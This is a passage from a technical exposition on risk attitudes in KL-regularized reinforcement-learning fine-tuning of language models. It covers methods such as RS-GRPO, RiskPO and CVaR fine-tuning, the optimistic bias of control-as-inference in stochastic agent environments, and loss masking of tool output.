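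Suppose a developer has two checkpoints for the hard problem. One succeeds half the time and keeps the reference's proportions within its right responses and within its wrong ones. The other has collapsed and always gives the unusual solution. The first has the higher average penalized return, 0.339 against 0.309, so a risk-neutral developer picks it. A risk-averse developer with b = 10 values the first at only 0.137 and picks the second, which is still worth 0.309 because its return is certain.

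High orders of Rényi divergence heavily penalize a policy for responses that are much more likely than under π*, such as the first checkpoint's wrong responses, which are over 100 times as likely. Low orders penalize these excesses less and put more weight on covering everything that π* would produce. Kataoka and colleagues accordingly associate risk aversion with policies that avoid unlikely regions of the target, and risk-seeking with policies that spread over all of it.

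*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* works through an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each sequence has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it is valid if its first and last tokens match. The reference produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, so its distribution over the last token depends only on the second token, not the first.

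At β = 0.1, training on the ordinary objective puts 97% of the probability on one sequence, the same token three times. As β shrinks, π* instead approaches the reference restricted to its valid sequences, which spreads its probability over nine sequences. In the trained model, the repeated-token sequence has a penalized return below 1 because it is more likely than under the reference, while any valid sequence that is less likely than under the reference has a penalized return above 1. The unrestricted optimum would make these returns equal, but the bigram model can't.

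A strongly risk-seeking buyer would choose a different policy from the same family. Li and Turner give a symmetry of the Rényi divergence which implies that a buyer just short of the boundary ranks policies by KL(π*‖π), the reverse of the usual order of arguments. This direction severely penalizes a policy for missing responses that π* would give. The bigram policy that scores best on nearly the same measure, with the restricted reference as the target, produces a valid sequence only 39% of the time but covers the valid sequences far better.

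Large language models are far more flexible than a bigram model, but the limitation may still apply. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work suggesting that even a check for one particular word may define a target that a token-by-token model cannot match. A network also uses the same weights for many prompts. When improving on one prompt makes another worse, a risk-averse objective emphasizes the prompts with low returns.

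Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each attempt automatically. Their target was the restricted reference, and they trained with divergences of different orders between 0 and 1. For any one prompt, these rank policies in the same way as Rényi divergences of the same order. Orders near 1, close to the risk-neutral case, gave the highest success rate on a single attempt, while low orders gave the best chance of at least one success in 256 attempts of all the methods compared. The optimum is the same for all these orders, so the trade-off comes from the models' failure to reach it.

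### Policies that have not finished training

Training may not reach the optimum even when the network can represent it. In the three-token example, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also trains a model that sees both earlier tokens and can therefore match π* exactly. Gradient ascent started from the reference still collapses when β is small.

The penalized return varies throughout training, and policy-gradient methods depend on that variation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the penalized objective vanishes as the variance of the penalized return goes to zero. This is harmless at π*, where no improvement is possible, but the variance can also be small far from the optimum. In the pass/fail example, the reference policy fails 99% of the time, and the variance of its penalized return is only 0.0099, compared with 0.073 for a policy that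 succeeds half the time.

Ito and Kashima's experiment suggests that risk attitude can affect a trained policy even when the exact optimum is the same. They trained controllers for a simulated pendulum with several values of the risk parameter. The simulation has no random forces, so by the theorem a single policy is optimal for all of these values. The controllers performed about equally well on the pendulum used in training. When the pendulum was 25% or 50% longer, performance worsened less for the more risk-averse controllers. At the longest length, some of the risk-neutral controller's episodes formed a separate cluster with poor performance.

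The likely cause is that the networks found different approximations to the same optimum. The evidence is weak because the comparison uses only one selected controller per setting. Training also failed when the magnitude of the risk parameter exceeded 0.03, so the experiment covers only mild risk attitudes.

### The reward itself still varies

Even when all five premises hold, the reward can vary while the penalized return stays constant. In the pass/fail example, right and wrong responses both have a penalized return of 0.181 under the optimal policy at β = 0.2, but a user gets a wrong answer 40% of the time. The KL term that offsets the lower reward of a wrong answer exists only in the training objective, so it doesn't compensate the user.

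Someone who cares about the worst outputs therefore needs a different measure. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's average reward is 0.996, but the average over its worst 1% of responses is 0.55. At β = 0.2, the average over the worst 10% is zero. The standard objective includes neither of these worst-case averages, and two policies with the same J can differ widely on both.

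### What β measures

Describing V* as a risk-seeking certainty equivalent is harmless when the five premises hold, because the value is correct and every risk attitude short of the boundary leads to the same policy. The description is misleading when someone takes β to measure how risk-seeking the trained model is.

As β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, Dora becomes more risk-seeking, and her price for a 1% chance of winning 1 rises from 0.181 to 0.770. Over the same range, the optimal policy's success rate rises from 60% to 99.99998%. The policy's reward becomes almost certain even as Dora becomes more risk-seeking, because a lower penalty lets training remove nearly all the risk of failure.

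The same behaviour can also correspond to very different values of β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the β needed to reach a 90% success rate. A reference model that succeeds 10% of the time needs β ≈ 0.228, and one that succeeds half the time needs β ≈ 0.455. One that succeeds 90% of the time needs an infinite β, which on the risk reading would make it risk-neutral. All three optimal policies give users the same lottery over right and wrong answers.

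A developer who mistakenly thought β controlled the model's risk appetite might raise it to get a more cautious model. But in the pass/fail example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the share of wrong answers from 0.4% to 40%.

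## Fine-tuning methods that add an explicit risk attitude

β does not control a trained model's risk attitude, so a developer who wants the model to have one must add it to the objective. Several recent methods do this. One applies the same exponential formula as V* to the policy being trained instead of the reference policy.

### One formula, two policies

V* = β log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(r/β)] is a fixed number for each prompt, because training doesn't change the reference policy. The new objective takes the average over the trained policy π:

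U_λ(π) = (1/λ) log E_{y∼π}[exp(λr(y))].

The risk parameter λ is the earlier b with its sign reversed, so a positive λ is risk-seeking and a negative one is risk-averse. As λ approaches zero, U_λ approaches the mean reward. The objective has no KL penalty.

With λ = 1/β, the two quantities are equal at the start of training, when the trained policy is still the reference. In the pass/fail example with λ = 10, U_λ starts at 0.540, rises to 0.931 at a 50% success rate, and reaches 1 when the model always succeeds. The objective in ordinary KL-regularized training with β = 0.1 has a maximum of 0.540, the same as the starting value of U_λ.

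Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, derive the gradient of the new objective. Differentiating the logarithm and using ∇π = π∇log π gives

∇U_λ(π) = E_{y∼π}[(w(y)/λ) ∇log π(y)], with w(y) = exp(λr(y)) / E_π[exp(λr)].

The weight w(y) is the factor by which an exponential tilt of the current policy would multiply the probability of y. Each update therefore resembles supervised learning on responses drawn from that tilt, which moves as the policy moves. Subtracting 1/λ from the multiplier leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces noise, so the score that training assigns to each response is

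A(y) = (w(y) − 1)/λ.

Jiang and colleagues use this as the response's advantage, in place of GRPO's usual one, and call the result RS-GRPO. In the example with λ = 10, a right response starts with a weight of 99.55 and a wrong one with 1/221, the same weights as in the tilt of the reference policy. When the success rate reaches 50%, the weight of a right response has fallen to 2.

### The best policies are the same for every λ

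Suppose that each response has a fixed reward, the policy can be any distribution, and there is no KL penalty. Then U_λ can't exceed the highest possible reward, and for any finite λ it reaches that maximum only if the policy always gives a highest-reward response. Dora and Emil would therefore both make winning certain if they could change the odds without a penalty.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that many policies attain the maximum expected reward when rewards are pass/fail. Adding a risk parameter does not distinguish among these policies, because each earns a reward of 1 with certainty. The earlier invariance result for penalized returns concerns the unique optimum under a positive KL coefficient.

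Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reach a similar conclusion about pass/fail training in general. They show that several common algorithms maximize an increasing function of the pass rate, the probability of a correct response to a prompt. REINFORCE maximizes the pass rate itself, a form of rejection sampling maximizes approximately its logarithm, and GRPO maximizes approximately the arcsine of its square root. If the policy is flexible enough and training finds the global optimum, the choice of function makes no difference. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the other functions to the plain pass rate, though they accept that the choice may affect the course of training.

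Any benefit from λ must then come from the path training takes, a network too limited to represent the optimum, or parameters shared across prompts.

### How risk-seeking can help training escape a trap

Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the effect on the training path with a problem that has 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the starting policy concentrates around a different peak, where the reward is 0.6. The policy has a separate parameter for every action, so it can represent the optimum. Ordinary training and training with λ below 4 settled at 0.6, while training with λ of 4 or more reached 1.0.

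An ordinary gradient step can make the best action less likely. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of choosing the best action, which has a reward of 1, a 90% chance of choosing one with a reward of 0.6, and a 9% chance of choosing one with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.55, so the middle action is slightly better than average. Because the policy picks it so often, the gradient step raises its probability at the expense of both others. With a learning rate of 1, the best action's probability falls from 1% to 0.97%.

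At λ = 8, the middle action counts as slightly worse than average, and the probability of the best action rises to 1.04%. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always raises the probability of the best actions, but that increasing λ eventually makes the improvement smaller. In this case, λ = 100 gives only 1.02%. At infinite λ, the objective is the highest reward the policy can produce, so any policy that sometimes finds the best action is already optimal under that objective.

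This trap needs an intermediate reward, and the language-model experiments with RS-GRPO use pass/fail rewards. For a prompt with pass rate p, the ordinary advantages are 1 − p for a right response and −p for a wrong one. The risk-seeking formula multiplies both by the same positive number,

(e^λ − 1) / (λ[1 + p(e^λ − 1)]).

On a single prompt, λ therefore changes the size of the step but not its direction. Across prompts, it changes how much each one counts in updating the shared network. Escaping the 0.6 peak is an advantage of risk-seeking, but it can't explain results on pass/fail problems.

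### Hard prompts count for more

The table gives the weight on the gradient of a prompt's pass rate. The relative weights within a column matter more than their overall size, which a developer can offset by adjusting the learning rate.

| Pass rate | λ = −2 | λ → 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 1 | 3.00 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
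| 99% | 3.00 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

MaxRL maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate. *CurveRL* proves that the risk-seeking gradient, multiplied by λ, approaches MaxRL's as λ grows, so the risk-seeking family runs from ordinary reinforcement learning to MaxRL. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is right. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses MaxRL's gradient as the sum, over every k, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. This helps explain why a risk-seeking objective would improve pass@k, because repeated attempts help most on prompts the model rarely solves.

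Two papers describe GRPO's weighting in opposite ways because they measure different things. *CurveRL* describes it as emphasizing very hard and very easy prompts, whereas *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as playing both down. Both use the same formula, but only the second description includes the factor of p(1 − p) in the gradient of the pass rate p, which is tiny at both extremes. With this factor included, GRPO's effective weight is 0.10 at a 1% pass rate and 0.50 at a 50% pass rate. By the same measure, RS-GRPO gives its largest weight to prompts with a 27% pass rate at λ = 2, and about a 2% pass rate at λ = 8.

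### What RS-GRPO achieved

RS-GRPO applies its risk measure to the model's sampled responses to each prompt, then takes a plain average over prompts. Jiang and colleagues trained five models on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty, then tested them on six sets of competition-style problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 for five of their seven comparisons, with λ = 2.

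| Model and training set | Untrained | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 4.9% / 28.7% | 24.5% / 40.0% | 26.4% / 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 4.9% / 28.7% | 23.7% / 41.8% | 24.8% / 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

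The gains in pass@32 are fairly consistent, at 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points, and pass@1 mostly improves too. In some comparisons, methods designed specifically for pass@k matched or beat RS-GRPO on pass@32. On the 7-billion-parameter model trained on deepmath103k, two of them reached 51.0% and 49.8%, compared with 48.3% for RS-GRPO, but their pass@1 was about two points lower.

The changes on individual problems are consistent with the prompt weights. Of the problems the GRPO model never solved, the RS-GRPO model solved 8% at least occasionally, while 3% moved the other way. It also became slightly less reliable on some problems the GRPO model always solved. When Jiang and colleagues raised λ, the models solved more training problems at least once, but the average training reward grew more slowly. They found λ = 2 the best compromise, and none of the schedules they tried for changing λ during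 training improved pass@1 further.

When given hundreds of attempts per problem, several models did worse after GRPO training than before it. RS-GRPO overcame this for three models but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the best policy for those two may have been too far from the starting point.

*CurveRL* extends prompt weighting by using a prompt's rank among recent pass rates and the number of prompts with similar rates. On two Qwen3 models, it raised average pass@64 by 5.9% and 9.7% over MaxRL and improved average pass@1. These gains suggest that the choice of prompt weights matters in practice, even though it cannot change the unrestricted optimum.

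### RiskPO and the case for caution

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite attitude, risk aversion, in *RiskPO*. Their method groups questions into bundles of five, counts the right answers in each bundle, and tracks the score cutoffs for the lowest and highest 20% of bundles. The objective gives the lowest 20% 1.5 times the normal weight and ignores the highest 20%.

Suppose the two cutoffs are 1 and 4 right answers. The formula then gives advantages of −4.5, −3, −2 and −1 to bundles with 0, 1, 2 and 3 right answers, and 0 to bundles with 4 or 5. The first right answer therefore raises the advantage by 1.5, each of the next three raises it by 1, and the fifth adds nothing. The risk measure covers both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, so a bundle can fall in the lower tail because its questions are hard or because the model happened to sample wrong answers.

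Ren and colleagues used RiskPO, without a KL penalty, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks was 46.65%, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Much of the lead over DAPO comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have only 30 problems each. RiskPO scored 33.3% on both, while DAPO scored 26.6% in 2024 and 30.0% in 2025, so RiskPO solved about two more problems in 2024 and one more in 2025.

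Another experiment tested the risk attitude itself by reversing the weighting to favour the highest-scoring bundles. On an easier benchmark, this risk-seeking version led for the first 50 steps but then stalled. It improved from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version improved from 52% to 56%. The risk-seeking version's entropy also fell sharply, whereas the risk-averse version's levelled off at about 0.2.

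The gain depends on bundling. With five questions per bundle, the average on two easier benchmarks was 68.25%, compared with 66.55% for GRPO, but with one question per bundle it was only 65.80%. Bundling also produces nonzero advantages when every response to a question is wrong, a case in which GRPO's advantages are all zero. Ren and colleagues say this provides a signal, but for a question the model never solves, the advantages depend only on how well it happened to answer the other four questions, so they average out and carry no information about how to solve it.

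Ren and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the higher entropy. Under an idealized update, entropy falls faster when high-advantage responses are already likely. They prove that risk aversion weakens this link if the model is unusually confident at both ends of the reward scale. Their evidence for that condition supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares easy and hard questions, while the entropy formula concerns different responses to a single question.

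### Do the two findings conflict?

RS-GRPO is risk-seeking about the responses to one prompt, while RiskPO is risk-averse about scores across bundles of prompts. Both make hard prompts count for more, so the methods conflict less than their labels suggest.

As an example, one model has pass rates of 10% and 90% on two prompts, and a second model has 49% on both. The first scores slightly higher under ordinary reinforcement learning's objective, the average pass rate, by 50% to 49%. The second scores higher under RS-GRPO's objective at λ = 2, by 0.709 to 0.601, and under a measure that uses only the worse prompt, by 49% to 10%. At λ = −2, which makes RS-GRPO's objective risk-averse, the first model scores higher, by 0.399 to 0.276.

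The reversal occurs because, for a positive λ, U_λ is a concave function of the pass rate, so an extra percentage point is worth more on a hard prompt than on an easy one. A positive λ therefore expresses both risk seeking within a prompt and aversion to inequality between prompts. *CurveRL* describes its emphasis on hard prompts as a risk-seeking preference suited to improving worst-case performance. The two parts of this description are consistent if the risk seeking applies to the responses sampled for a given prompt and the worst case refers to variation across prompts.

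RiskPO's failed risk-seeking version gave more weight to bundles on which the model already did well, so its weighting was nearly the reverse of RS-GRPO's. That version's loss of entropy isn't evidence against RS-GRPO either, because Jiang and colleagues measured the lowest entropy at λ = 0. Both sets of results support giving hard prompts more weight than ordinary training does.

Risk-seeking and lower-tail objectives could really conflict if responses to the same prompt earned graded rewards. A risk-seeking objective would then emphasize the best responses, while a lower-tail objective for each prompt would emphasize eliminating the worst. Neither set of language-model experiments tests this, because both use pass/fail rewards on each question.

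### Training on the worst results

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) try to prevent rare toxic outputs by optimizing conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. In each round, the model responds once to every prompt in a batch, and a reward model scores the responses. Training starts with the full batch, so that the model also learns from successes, and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring responses. The method keeps the KL penalty toward a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

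The risk measure applies to the combined randomness of prompts and sampled responses. With one response per prompt, the method can't separate low scores caused by hostile prompts from those caused by unlucky sampling.

The main experiments use GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on three tasks. One is to continue a film review in a positive tone, and the other two are to continue text without toxicity. These are the average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs in brackets. Higher scores are better.

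| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Risk-averse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The reductions in toxicity are large compared with the variation between runs, but the result for film reviews is less certain. A single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, also improved the score on negative reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11. These averages show that the method helps on difficult prompts, but they don't measure how often it prevents a rare toxic response to an ordinary prompt.

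Risk-averse fine-tuning slightly reduced fluency. On film reviews, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts sample text better, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Training on a smaller share of the worst responses raised both the reward and the perplexity. A higher reward did not always mean a sensible review. In one sample, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which earns a much better sentiment score but makes little sense as a review.

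### Limiting drift from the reference

Risk can also refer to drift from the reference policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a term to the DPO loss that measures this drift at each token. The term uses the log ratio of a possible next token's probability under the reference to its probability under the trained model. The average of this log ratio over tokens drawn from the reference would be a KL divergence with the reference as its first argument, the reverse of the usual penalty. Zhang and colleagues replace the average with conditional value at risk or an entropic risk measure, then sum the results over the response.

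The randomness here comes from the reference policy's choice of tokens, and the quantity at risk is drift, not reward. The theory begins with a Bellman equation that applies the risk measure to the value of the next state. The measure has no effect there because the chosen token determines that state. The final loss applies the measure to the draw of the token, where it does have an effect. Zhang and colleagues require a concave risk measure in the set-up but describe a convex one when they analyse the loss, so it is unclear which tail should get more weight.

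The experiments tested the risk-aware method with GPT-2 Large on film reviews and with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on human preferences between dialogue responses. The method generally predicted preferences at least as accurately as earlier methods, with less drift. The closest comparison is with token-level DPO, which uses the plain average. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the two versions of the risk-aware method had length-adjusted win rates of 53.9% and 55.7%. The corresponding versions of token-level DPO had 53.0% and 52.2%, and ordinary DPO had 44.7%.

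Zhang and colleagues report these as win rates against a GPT-4 preview model. Such small models are unlikely to be better than GPT-4 overall, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the absolute rates. The risk measure itself adds between 0.9 and 3.5 points, much less than the gap between the risk-aware method and ordinary DPO.

RS-GRPO, RiskPO and the two methods for toxicity and drift all treat a response's score as known, so none of them accounts for the possibility that the score is wrong.

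## Random replies from tools, users and environments

When an agent searches the web, runs programs or talks with customers, the same query or message may get a different reply each time. The first premise behind the result that risk attitude drops out was that the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state. Random replies violate this premise, so the best value of the penalized objective differs from β log Z computed over whole histories. A history is the complete record of an interaction, including the prompt, the model's tokens and every reply.

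### Averaging over chance or betting on it

Suppose that after the text s the model completes an action a, such as a search query, and the environment produces the next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). Training cannot change p. The penalized objective is an average over histories, so the value of the action is the average value of what may follow:

Q*(s, a) = E_{s′}[V*(s′)].

The model's own choice among actions still follows the soft Bellman equation.

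The trajectory tilt takes the probability of each complete history, produced by the reference policy and the environment together, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales. Working backwards from the end of the history gives a different rule for the environment's move:

Q_tilt(s, a) = β log E_{s′}[exp(V_tilt(s′)/β)].

The tilt uses the same formula for both kinds of randomness, which gives Emil's price for the menu when applied to the model's tokens and Dora's price for the ticket when applied to the environment's reply. The averaging rule and the tilt's rule give the same result when only one next state is possible.

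The tree with two branches shows how far apart they can be. A leads to a sure reward of 0.5, B leads to a reward of 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy picks each branch half the time. When the model chose every branch, the optimal policy picked B 60% of the time and then made success almost certain. Now suppose that B sends a request which a server accepts at random 1% of the time, whatever the model writes. With β = 0.1:

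| | Penalized optimum | Trajectory tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B | 0.010 | 0.540 |
| Probability of picking B | 0.7% | 59.9% |
| Probability of winning after B, according to the formula | 1% | 99.6% |
| Mean reward, according to the formula | 0.496 | 0.797 |
| Mean reward in the real environment | 0.496 | 0.207 |
| Value at the start | 0.431 | 0.522 |

The policy taken from the trajectory tilt earns 0.207, less than the untrained reference's 0.255. It picks B as though the server would accept nearly every request.

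No policy can reach the tilt's value of 0.522. The regret identity still holds for histories, so J(π) equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the histories that π produces to the tilted ones. That divergence can fall to zero when the model chooses every token, but not here, because B almost always leads to a win in the tilted histories and almost never does in real ones. The smallest divergence any policy can achieve is 0.905 nats. Multiplied by β, this gives the gap of 0.091 between the tilt's value and the best policy's value of 0.431.

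Risk attitude again affects the best policy. Under the penalized optimum, the penalized return is 0.431 after A, 1.421 after B and a win, and 0.421 after B and a loss. The two outcomes of B average 0.431, so the optimum gives both actions the same average return, but the return after B still depends on the outcome. A cautious buyer would therefore pick B less often than Emil does.

### Levine's diagnosis

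Treating control as probabilistic inference leads to the optimistic rule. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to each step that marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward and is at most zero. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action given that every step is optimal. This yields the ordinary soft Bellman equation when the dynamics are deterministic, and the log-average-exponential rule when they are random. Levine calls the latter rule optimistic because a single very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when bad outcomes are far more likely.

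The error arises because conditioning on success changes the probability of everything uncertain in a history, including the environment's replies. Someone who hears that an agent picked B and did well can rightly infer that the server accepted the request, but the agent can't rely on that inference while it is still deciding. Levine describes the resulting policy as one in which the agent assumes it can control the dynamics, subject to a penalty for departing from the true ones.

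That assumption is most dangerous with rare disasters. Suppose one shell command always earns a reward of 0.5, while another earns 0.6 with probability 99% and destroys data with probability 1%, earning −10. The second command has a mean reward of 0.494, so the penalized objective slightly favours the first. Under the trajectory tilt at β = 0.1, the second command has a value of 0.599 and is chosen 73% of the time if the reference policy gives both commands equal probability. Changing the −10 to −1,000 lowers the mean to about −9.4 but leaves the tilt's value at 0.599. A 1% chance of disaster can lower that value by at most 0.1 × log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.001, however bad the disaster is.

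Levine solves this problem by holding the dynamics and the distribution of starting states at their true values and optimizing only the policy. The environment's probabilities then cancel from the KL divergence, and the averaging rule applies again. In inference terms, this finds the closest approximation to the tilted distribution over histories among the distributions a policy can produce. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading therefore holds in a weaker form, in which fine-tuning an agent approximates the posterior over histories but generally cannot equal it.

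*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the same diagnosis, but it isn't independent support because Levine is a co-author. It calls the optimistic rule "maximum entropy" reinforcement learning, whereas Levine's tutorial also uses that name for the repaired objective, so readers can't tell from the name alone how a method handles chance.

A separate objection concerns the agent's uncertainty about its environment rather than randomness in the environment. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) considers a chain of L states whose last state has a fixed reward of either +1 or −1, but the agent does not know which. A good explorer finds out by walking to the end once. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this family, leaves the chain with probability one half at each state, so it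 needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. Holding the dynamics fixed does not solve this problem, because the algorithm fails by ignoring what the agent would learn from visiting the last state.

### One formula with two prices

Bhole and colleagues put the averaging rule and the optimistic rule into a single problem by giving the policy and the environment separate KL penalties. Converted from costs to rewards, their objective is

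E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β_env KL(τ‖p),

where τ is an imagined version of the environment's probabilities p, and both divergences add up along the history. The solution uses β for the model's choices and β_env for the environment's:

V(s) = β log E_{a∼π_ref}[exp(Q(s, a)/β)]

Q(s, a) = β_env log E_{s′}[exp(V(s′)/β_env)].

If β_env is infinite, changing the environment is prohibitively expensive, and the result is the penalized objective with its plain average. If β_env equals β, the result is the trajectory tilt. A negative β_env turns the imagined environment into an opponent that picks unfavourable replies. For the tree at β = 0.1:

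| β_env | Value of B | Probability of picking B | Mean reward in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (worst case) | 0.001 | 0.68% | 0.497 |
| Infinite (plain average) | 0.010 | 0.74% | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.79% | 0.496 |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 4.0% | 0.481 |
| 0.1 (trajectory tilt) | 0.540 | 59.9% | 0.207 |
| 0.05 | 0.770 | 93.7% | 0.041 |

The worst-case setting gets marginally more reward than the penalized optimum because it moves slightly further from the reference, but the extra penalty outweighs the gain. In a deterministic environment, β_env would have no effect and every row would be identical, because any imagined change to the dynamics would give positive probability to an impossible outcome and so incur an infinite penalty.

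The table also shows that a real risk attitude would enter an agent's training through β_env, which sets the agent's attitude to randomness in the replies it receives. β sets how far the policy may move from the reference. The trajectory tilt uses the same value for both, so lowering β to allow more learning also makes the agent more willing to gamble on favorable replies.

Setting the two penalty coefficients equal makes computation simpler. Bhole and colleagues show that exp(V/β) is then a plain average over histories that the reference policy generates, so a developer can estimate it by running the reference policy many times in parallel, without working backwards through the steps. This method doesn't work when the coefficients differ, because the calculation has to alternate between two kinds of average in the order in which the model and the environment move.

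*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a one-step example. Two actions have equal starting probabilities, and action i gives a reward of 1 with probability rᵢ and 0 otherwise. With the coefficient set to 1, the entropy-regularized optimum weights each action by exp(rᵢ), the exponential of its mean reward. Control as inference weights it by the mean of the exponentiated reward, rᵢe + (1 − rᵢ).

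With success rates of 90% and 10%, the two rules hardly differ at this coefficient. The penalized optimum picks the better action 69.0% of the time, and the tilt picks it 68.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, those figures become 99.97% and 90%. As β shrinks further, successful outcomes dominate the weight the tilt gives each action, so the odds of picking the better one approach the ratio of the success rates, nine to one, and go no higher. The tilt therefore gets less reward on average than the penalized optimum, even though neither action is a long shot.

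### Final rewards do not separate luck from skill

The training methods Q♯ and A*-PO estimate V* from the reference policy's final rewards, treating all randomness as if the model controlled it. Both are correct if the model chooses every token. If a server's random reply decides the outcome of B, they estimate values for the tilted distribution instead of V*. Q♯ would then make the model choose B 59.9% of the time, and A*-PO's first stage would converge to 0.522 instead of 0.431. The error would do A*-PO little harm as long as it trains on fresh samples, because the estimate then serves only as a baseline.

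Steering by the mean reward performed badly on the original tree but is exactly right on this one. It gives A a weight of exp(5) and B a weight of exp(0.1), so the model picks B 0.7% of the time. The record of final rewards is the same in both trees, with the reference policy succeeding once in a hundred attempts after B. A developer can't tell from that record whether the 99 failures came from poor choices, which training can correct, or from bad luck, which it can't.

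In a real agent task, some failures come from the model's tokens and others from the environment's replies, so neither a plain average nor the exponential formula is correct for the whole task. A method has to average over the environment's replies and apply the exponential formula to the model's tokens, one step at a time. Ordinary squared-error learning of Q* does the averaging automatically, because when the same action leads to different next states, the estimate that minimizes the squared error is their average value.

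Imitating successful runs raises the same problem. Earlier, a filter that kept each reference response with probability proportional to exp(r/β) reproduced the optimal policy exactly. Of 10,000 histories from the new tree, about 5,000 take A, and the filter keeps 34 of them. About 50 take B and win, and the filter keeps all 50. It keeps almost none of the 4,950 that take B and lose. A model trained to imitate the kept histories will pick B about 60% of the time, and its expected reward in a live environment will be 0.207.

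Bhole and colleagues explain this by treating both policies as approximations to the same tilted histories, with the mismatch measured in opposite directions. Minimizing the divergence from the policy's histories to the tilted ones gives the penalized optimum, while minimizing it in the other direction, as standard imitation learning does, gives the optimistic policy. So a developer who trains an agent on its best runs selects partly for luck, even if every run in the data is genuine.

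### Prompts are a random draw too

The prompt is the first part of a history that the model does not choose. Levine notes that conditioning on success changes the distribution of starting states as well as the dynamics. In fine-tuning, a tilt over the whole data set therefore gives more weight to prompts on which the reference model already does well.

The earlier mixture has two equally common prompts, which the reference solves 1% and 50% of the time. Their optimal values average 0.735 at β = 0.1. Pooling all responses before taking the logarithm instead gives β log E_x[Z(x)] ≈ 0.863, but the easier prompt would then make up 98% of the tilted data. Improving the model will not make users ask easier questions, so the policy again cannot achieve the higher value.

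Pooling leaves the optimal policy for each prompt unchanged, so it does harm only because the prompts share weights. If a developer filters all responses together and trains on those that pass, the training set will have about 50 examples for the easier prompt for every one for the harder prompt, and a network with limited capacity will fit the easier prompt better. Normalizing within each prompt, for instance by keeping equal numbers of responses, avoids this.

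Pooling also makes a prompt's weight depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. At β = 0.1, adding 1 to every score for a prompt multiplies that prompt's weight in the pooled data by about 22,000. The raters' comparisons don't determine this added constant, yet it could make one prompt dominate the training data.

### Why training ignores the text that tools write

In an agent's history, the model's tokens alternate with search results, program output or a user's messages. The log-probability of the history is a sum of terms from all of these. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's weights, so they contribute nothing to the gradient of the average reward. They also cancel from the KL divergence because the trained and reference policies face the same environment. In both cases, only the sum over the model's own tokens remains.

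Developers implement this with a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that removes the environment's tokens from the training loss but leaves them in the text the model reads. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine, using a KL-regularized objective over text that mixed the model's tokens with retrieved passages. It masked the retrieved passages out of the policy loss and, in the version trained with GRPO, out of the KL term. With a 7-billion-parameter model and PPO, average accuracy on seven question-answering data sets was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. Accuracy was higher with the mask on all seven, but the comparison covers only one model and one training method.

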